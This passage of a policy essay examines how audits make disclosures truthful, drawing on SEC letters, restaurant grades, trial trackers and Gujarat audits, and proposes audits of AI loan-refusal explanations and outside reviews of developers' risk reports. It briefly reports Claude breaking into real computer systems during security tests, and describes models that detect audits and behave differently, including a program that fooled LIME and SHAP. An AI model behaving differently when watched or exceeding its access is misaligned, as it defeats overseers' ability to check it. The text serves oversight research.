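The SEC uses a much cheaper check, in which its staff read companies' filings. The law requires them to review every listed company at least once every three years. When they find a possible deficiency, they send the company a comment letter asking it to clarify something or provide more information (Johnston and Petacchi 2017, *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*). The SEC later publishes the letters and the company's answers. The company doesn't choose or pay its reviewers, which was also true of the car lenders that the CFPB examined.

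The questions are often hard to answer with boilerplate. In recent letters reviewed by the consulting firm Stout, the staff asked companies to name the causes of a change in revenue and put a figure on each one. In letters about goodwill, the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought, the staff asks for the methods and key assumptions behind the valuation, according to Mondaq's *Fewer comment letters, sharper focus*.

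An SEC comment letter can also influence companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the risk sections of annual reports from companies that had received no letter but had reason to expect one, because the SEC had questioned the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. These companies changed their risk sections more the following year than other companies did.

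Some of the changes made the reports more specific. The researchers measured this by removing wording common across companies or within the industry and counting what was left as company-specific information. After the SEC sent a letter to the industry leader, companies that had not received one included more of this information. The companies that added more were less likely to get a letter about their next report. *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms* examines another route, in which an accounting firm learns from one client's letter what the SEC objects to and applies the lesson to its other clients.

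This is encouraging for a checker with few staff, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the SEC doesn't choose companies at random. If a new danger such as a wave of cyberattacks hits an industry, the staff may write to the leading company while the others rewrite their risk sections for their own reasons. More specific text may also be false, and the study didn't compare what companies wrote with their files.

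### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County introduced posted hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Bubb used this study against Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Fung, Graham and Weil treated restaurant grades as a model for other disclosures. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted similar grades.

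A grade is reliable only if the inspection behind it is. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) reported the near-universal A grades in San Diego and the inconsistent scores in New York mentioned in the first section. Ho also found that grading in New York drew inspectors away from more serious hazards because they had to spend time resolving grade disputes.

In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% at the start of the grading program to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The restaurants may have become cleaner, or the inspectors may have become more generous. Makofske (*Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, 2020) points out that posting a letter instead of the full score gives people a strong incentive to manipulate scores just below the cutoff for a better grade. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive near the pollution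 limit, but the back-checks revealed which readings were false. Independent repeat inspections could have revealed which restaurant scores were false.

The finding on illness has since lost most of its support. Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere in California:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

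The comparison works only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the trends would have differed. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state, peaking in 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. The original data began in 1995, so they showed Los Angeles recovering from an outbreak that had spared the north.

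Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent benefit. In one version of the test, reported in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), admissions fell by about 27% both in the parts of Los Angeles where grades were compulsory and in the neighboring counties.

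The original analysis also wrongly assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers and appendicitis, followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. It used the other illnesses as an extra comparison, but they were rising while food-borne illness was falling. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbors, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed in a reply that the corrected analysis was more trustworthy. They still found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho consider this implausible because the benefit would have had to spread across ten counties at once, when inspectors needed months to grade the more than 20,000 restaurants in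 Los Angeles. The outbreak is the better explanation, since the decline began in 1994 and farms had introduced stricter safety measures for eggs.

None of this proves that grades have no effect on health. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary so much by chance that even a real 20% drop would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state in the five years after grading began. Ho's earlier study had found no visible benefit there, but it was published only two years after grading began. The newer result could be right, though it depends on the same kind of comparison that went wrong in California.

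### Public lists of overdue trial results

Drug trials let us look separately at a duty to disclose, publicity for those who ignore it, and penalties. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of completion. The FDA can fine them more than $10,000 for each day of delay. In 2018 researchers at Oxford launched the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that names the sponsors of overdue trials and adds up the fines the government could have collected.

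DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, a few months after the tracker appeared, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone. The legal duty produced results from many sponsors, but publicity without fines brought no visible improvement. There was no comparison group, so reporting might have become worse without the publicity.

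Publicity seems to have worked better in Britain, where universities faced no fines either. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had posted results for half of the trials due on the European register, but universities and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for only 11% of theirs. In early 2019, a committee of the British Parliament warned universities that it might call them in to explain themselves. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) found that large British universities went from reporting a minority of their due trials to reporting the great majority within about three years. This too is a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a list of names has more effect when someone with authority uses it.

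The trackers can cover every registered trial because a program only has to check whether and when results were reported. They don't check whether the results are true.

### The evidence for each part of an audit

| Part of the audit | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks and pays the auditor | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat | Randomized, but only as part of a package |
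| Back-checks | The Gujarat package, and auditors who became more accurate after a surprise check | Randomized for the package, tentative for back-checks alone |
| Pay for accuracy | The jump in reported pollution when the bonus began | Before-and-after, with a comparison group |
| Penalties for bad findings | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut pollution most | A pattern within the experiment, which did not vary the penalties |
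| Questions to a few companies that others can see | More specific risk reports after SEC letters to industry leaders | Comparison of companies without randomization |
| Publicity alone | Restaurant grades and overdue trials | Disputed or mixed |

The Gujarat audits and the SEC's letters are the clearest successes. In both, someone the company had not chosen examined that company's particular case, and the company had reason to worry about the consequences. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence than the letters that this kind of review makes disclosures more truthful, because it compared the reports with independent measurements.

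Independent auditors can still be inconsistent. New York's restaurant inspections were, even though restaurants neither pick nor pay their inspectors. Back-checks are therefore useful even if every auditor is honest, because they also show when two auditors would judge the same case differently.

A back-check also needs something to measure again. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same chimney ten days later and take another sample. Some disclosures about AI can't be checked this way. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by questioning a finished model whether its developer got people's consent before using their data. An auditor would need the developer's records, and couldn't check the disclosure if the developer never kept any.

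## How these audits would work on AI explanations

An auditor can back-check the reason in a refusal letter if the lender has kept everything needed to repeat the decision. The auditor can also change one fact and see whether the result changes, which Gujarat's engineers could not do at a chimney. No regulator appears to have run a complete audit of this kind. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, and it would work much the same way for an employer that screens job applicants with software.

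### One audit from start to finish

For an audit to work, the lender has to save a record of each decision as it makes it. The record needs the applicant's data exactly as the model received them, the version of the model and its instructions, the result, and the letter. If the lender reconstructs any of this later, the auditor may test a different decision. Colorado's draft rules would make deployers name the sources of a person's data on request, so some deployers would need part of this record anyway.

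The regulator assigns an auditor and pays the fee from a central fund. The auditor takes the full list of refusals, checks it against the lender's numbered applications in case some are missing, and draws a random sample.

Suppose the sample includes the woman who wanted a delivery van. In its letter, the lender said it refused her because her repayments were $1,150 a month, and that it would have approved the loan if they were $1,000 or less. The auditor reruns her file unchanged. If the model now approves her, either the record is incomplete or the model is inconsistent, and the auditor has to find out which before going on. If it refuses her again, the auditor lowers her repayments to $990 and reruns the file. The auditor then restores the $1,150 and changes her postcode, which the letter didn't mention.

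| Result with lower repayments | Result with a different postcode | What it suggests about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | The stated reason fits |
| Refused | Approved | The stated reason is wrong |
| Approved | Approved | The stated reason is true, but the letter left out another that mattered as much |
| Refused | Refused | The promise of approval is false, and the cause is something else or a combination |

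The auditor can't test every factor that a letter leaves out, so it makes sense to pick some at random and some that the lender would least like to admit using, such as age, sex or postcode.

The auditor next checks whether different cases get different letters. Counting repeated sentences used to be enough to find boilerplate, but a language model can word the same empty letter in many ways. A matching test is harder to pass with boilerplate. The auditor removes the name and address from each letter and gives it to a reader with four files, one of which is the applicant's. If readers pick the right file only a quarter of the time, they are guessing, so the letters contain nothing specific to each case. A higher rate shows that the letters contain specific details, but those details can still be false.

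Finally, the auditor contacts the people in the sample and asks which figure in the letter they would check, whether anything in their file is wrong, and whether they had relevant evidence that nobody considered. The woman could mention the debt she cleared in the spring. Rerunning the model would not reveal that mistake, because every run would use the same wrong figure. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most disputes over such decisions by negotiating with the decision-maker rather than going to court. The auditor should therefore also record how many people used the letter to get a correction or a review.

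A second auditor then repeats a randomly chosen part of the work. Without this check, the first auditor could invent results without running the tests, as some auditors in Gujarat did with dust readings.

### How many cases to check

Let d be the share of a lender's explanations that are bad, and n the number of cases in the sample. The chance that one random case is fine is 1 − d, and the chance that all n are fine is (1 − d) multiplied by itself n times. So

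chance of finding at least one bad explanation = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5% of the explanations are bad, a sample of 59 gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

| Share of explanations that are bad | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the sample is random, 59 cases work about as well for a lender with 100,000 refusals as for one with 5,000.

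The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad explanation in the sample. If the tests catch only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 59 cases falls to about 78%, and the auditor needs 119 cases to get back to 95%. Conversely, if the tests wrongly flag 5% of true explanations, a lender whose explanations are all true has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 59 cases. Somebody therefore has to examine each flagged case by hand before the regulator penalizes anyone.

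Finding one bad explanation shows that the lender has a problem but not how large it is. Suppose the auditor finds three in 59. That is about 5%, but samples this small vary so much by chance that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%. For larger samples, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)

With d at 5%, the auditor needs about 456 cases to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, and about 1,825 to estimate it to within one. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Estimates for particular groups need their own samples. If a tenth of refused applicants are over 65, a sample of 59 will contain about six of them, which is too few to show whether older applicants get worse explanations.

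A regulator could start with 59 cases from each lender and draw several hundred only if auditors find a problem in the small sample. If a case takes half a day and costs $400, an invented figure, the small sample costs $23,600 and the large one $182,400. For the first section's example lender, which sent 100,000 refusals, that is 24 cents or $1.82 per letter.

### Where the tests break down

**Models that change or answer at random.** Developers often update commercial models and withdraw old versions, so auditors may be unable to test the version that made a decision. To reduce this problem, a lender can pay its supplier to keep each version available to auditors for a fixed period, and the regulator can audit within weeks of the decision. Because a model can also give different answers to the same file, auditors need to run each file many times. If the model refuses the woman's original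 file in 18 of 20 runs and the file with lower repayments in only 3 of 20, the repayments clearly matter. Running 59 cases in three versions, 20 times each, takes 3,540 runs, which is little work for a computer. If the model refuses her unchanged file in 11 of 20 runs, an honest lender would have to tell her in its letter that the decision was close to a coin toss.

**Interacting factors.** Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts are too high and anyone who recently missed a payment, and an applicant has both problems. A letter that lists only her debts gives a true reason, but lowering them doesn't get her approved. The auditor has to change both facts together to see this. As with SHAP, there are usually too many combinations to test them all.

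Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier tests for changing only one fact at a time, and partly for that reason, they change up to two in their own cases. They also warn against changing too much. In an example they cite, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The explanation doesn't cover dollar bills, so someone who must predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill has to guess. A wrong guess would be weak evidence about whether the explanation was faithful. An auditor can avoid this problem by using real applicants who differ from the original in only a few respects, though a small lender may not have enough of them. To get one score for the whole sample, the auditor could calculate the normalized gain from these cases.

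**Decisions shared with a person.** An auditor can rerun the software but not the employee who made the final decision after seeing its result. The lender can have employees write down their reasons before any software drafts the letter. The auditor can also give the file to a second employee, without the software's result or the letter, and compare the two employees' decisions and reasons. If the second employee agrees, the stated reason is more believable, but this doesn't prove that the first employee decided because of it. To test for a hidden influence such as a postcode, the auditor would have to give altered copies of many files to different employees and compare how often they refuse. This takes a lot of staff time and shows whether postcodes affect decisions on average, not whether one affected this applicant.

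Lenders may object that an audit would expose their model to competitors or help applicants cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that regulators shouldn't take such claims at face value, because secrecy can also hide bias or poor work. In their view, applicants game the system only when they get a good result they don't deserve. A borrower who learns the debt limit and pays off a loan is not gaming the system, because she has become a better risk.

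They also point out that applicants, competitors and the public need different information, so a lender can show an auditor what it withholds from everyone else. They would begin with figures that reveal no secrets, such as how often the system makes each kind of error for each group. If the figures showed a suspicious pattern, the lender would have to justify itself or disclose more. This is an easy way to decide whom to examine closely, but in lending the error figures are incomplete. A lender can count the approved borrowers who default, but it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Shen and colleagues describe a similar compromise for training data, in which an outsider can ask whether a particular document is in the dataset without seeing the rest.

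A lender that rents a model over the internet can rerun cases through the developer's service, but it has no direct access to the model and may not know whether the developer has changed it in the meantime. Large banks can demand fixed versions and access for auditors in their contracts. Small lenders have less bargaining power, so the law may have to require developers to provide both. A lender could instead run a freely available model on its own computers. It would then control the version, but it would need more technical staff and might have to accept a weaker model.

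If auditors change debts and postcodes every year, a lender or its supplier can train the system to do well on exactly those changes. The auditor should therefore keep the planned changes secret until the lender has handed over its records. Some changes should be new each year, and others should be repeated so the auditor can tell whether the lender has improved. Some altered applications should also go through the lender's ordinary channel, because a system that can detect an audit could behave differently during it. The program that fooled LIME and SHAP in 2020 did this by recognizing artificial applicants.

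### Outside reviews of developers' own reports

Developers of the most capable models publish reports on whether those models are dangerous. These reports explain a judgment about a whole system rather than a decision about one person, but they raise the same problem, because readers don't have the developer's evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on the Claude models.

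METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's judgment that, as of July, the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it asked only for minor changes, which did not alter the conclusions.

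The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

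Two other passages show how small such an omission can be. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording fit Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have fit an estimate of 1.3 equally well.

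The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic uses it in judging whether AI research is becoming dangerously automated. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text have varied from one review to the next:

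| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of testing | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| November, speed of AI research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Remove non-public information |

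METR (2026) did the September review under an unpaid agreement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November review either, and puts the staff at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did supply free use of its models.

The November review had the best access, but readers saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

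### How independent these reviews are

The reviews have found faults. When METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion about risk but considered its evidence inadequate, and based its own view partly on other tests.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting files for METR later came across transcripts the search had missed, and that these contained a fourth case.

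These arrangements still lack most of the protections that Gujarat's auditors had under the new rules. Anthropic picked METR and can presumably end its access. METR works unpaid, which removes the most obvious reason to please the company, but it needs access and may hesitate to risk losing it. No second team is known to repeat a random part of METR's work, and doing so would be difficult when a conclusion depends on weighing confidential evidence open to several readings.

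*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research center with employees of AI companies. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of those staff. Gyges is right about the authority, but METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, so the ties haven't made its reviews worthless.

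Gyges wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic set out new terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The EconoTimes article also quotes a policy chief at Hugging Face, another AI company, who considers expertise and repeatable tests as important as access. Repeatable tests would make back-checks possible.

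Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere take a different approach that needs no permission. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 items of information they might disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 to 40. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the average as 41, still four points above 2023.

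The index's main strength is that developers neither choose nor pay the people who score them. But like the trackers of overdue drug trials, it gives credit for disclosures without checking whether they are true, so a developer could raise its score with a detailed but false statement.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a state law signed in July 2026 as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, these developers won't be able to avoid an audit by not inviting one. Judging by Gujarat, the audits' value will depend on who picks and pays the auditors, whether anyone repeats part of their work, and what happens after a bad finding. The law covers developers, so the audits won't directly test the letters that lenders and employers send.

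### The risk of a new routine

Heavier audits could lead to more of the box-ticking they are meant to prevent. A lender could buy "audit-ready" software that stores every record and passes the standard tests, yet still send applicants useless letters. Michael Power's account of auditing gives good reason to expect this, since he describes organizations producing records because auditors can follow them. Auditors may also prefer tests that are easy to defend, such as counting complete files, to judging whether a letter helped anyone.

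Cotra (2026) makes a related objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks outside groups have a valuable role, but worries that talk of auditing AI developers is premature. The companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can therefore offer only an opinion, and a yearly official opinion could reassure people more than it should.

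Her objection applies much less to refusal letters. An auditor can test a claim like "We would have approved the loan if your repayments were $1,000 or less" in minutes. Rotating the tests, back-checking the auditors and asking recipients what they could do with a letter would make a routine harder to establish, though none of these measures rules it out. Regulators could also help by publishing each lender's rate of false explanations instead of a pass or fail, because a pass mark encourages manipulation near the cutoff, as restaurant grades do.

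The other common objection is that audits will discourage useful systems. Their cost is modest for a large lender, but a small one with 500 refusals a year would pay about $47 a letter for the 59-case sample, more than the $40 that a true explanation costs in the first section's example. Small lenders often buy the same software, so a regulator could test the shared method once and then check only a few letters from each lender. Those checks are still needed because testing the method alone would miss a lender that had set up the software badly.

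Fear of failing an audit could also push lenders toward simpler models that are easier to explain. If a simpler model was less accurate, it could refuse some applicants who would have repaid. But if a lender can't show that its stated reasons are true, an applicant who acts on them may spend months paying off the wrong debt. A regulator can reduce the fear by giving lenders time to fix faults they find and report themselves, and keeping the largest penalties for lenders that hide faults.

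If an audit duty covered only software, lenders could escape it by having an employee approve every refusal, and the employee's reasons are much harder to test than the model's. Regulation B avoids this problem by requiring true reasons whether a person or a model made the decision, and an audit duty could also cover both.

Nobody knows how large any of these effects would be. A regulator could find out as Duflo and her colleagues did in Gujarat, by choosing at random which lenders to audit first. After a year, it would test letters from both groups of lenders with changes that neither group had seen. It would also compare how many of each group's applicants had corrected an error, won a review or got a loan.
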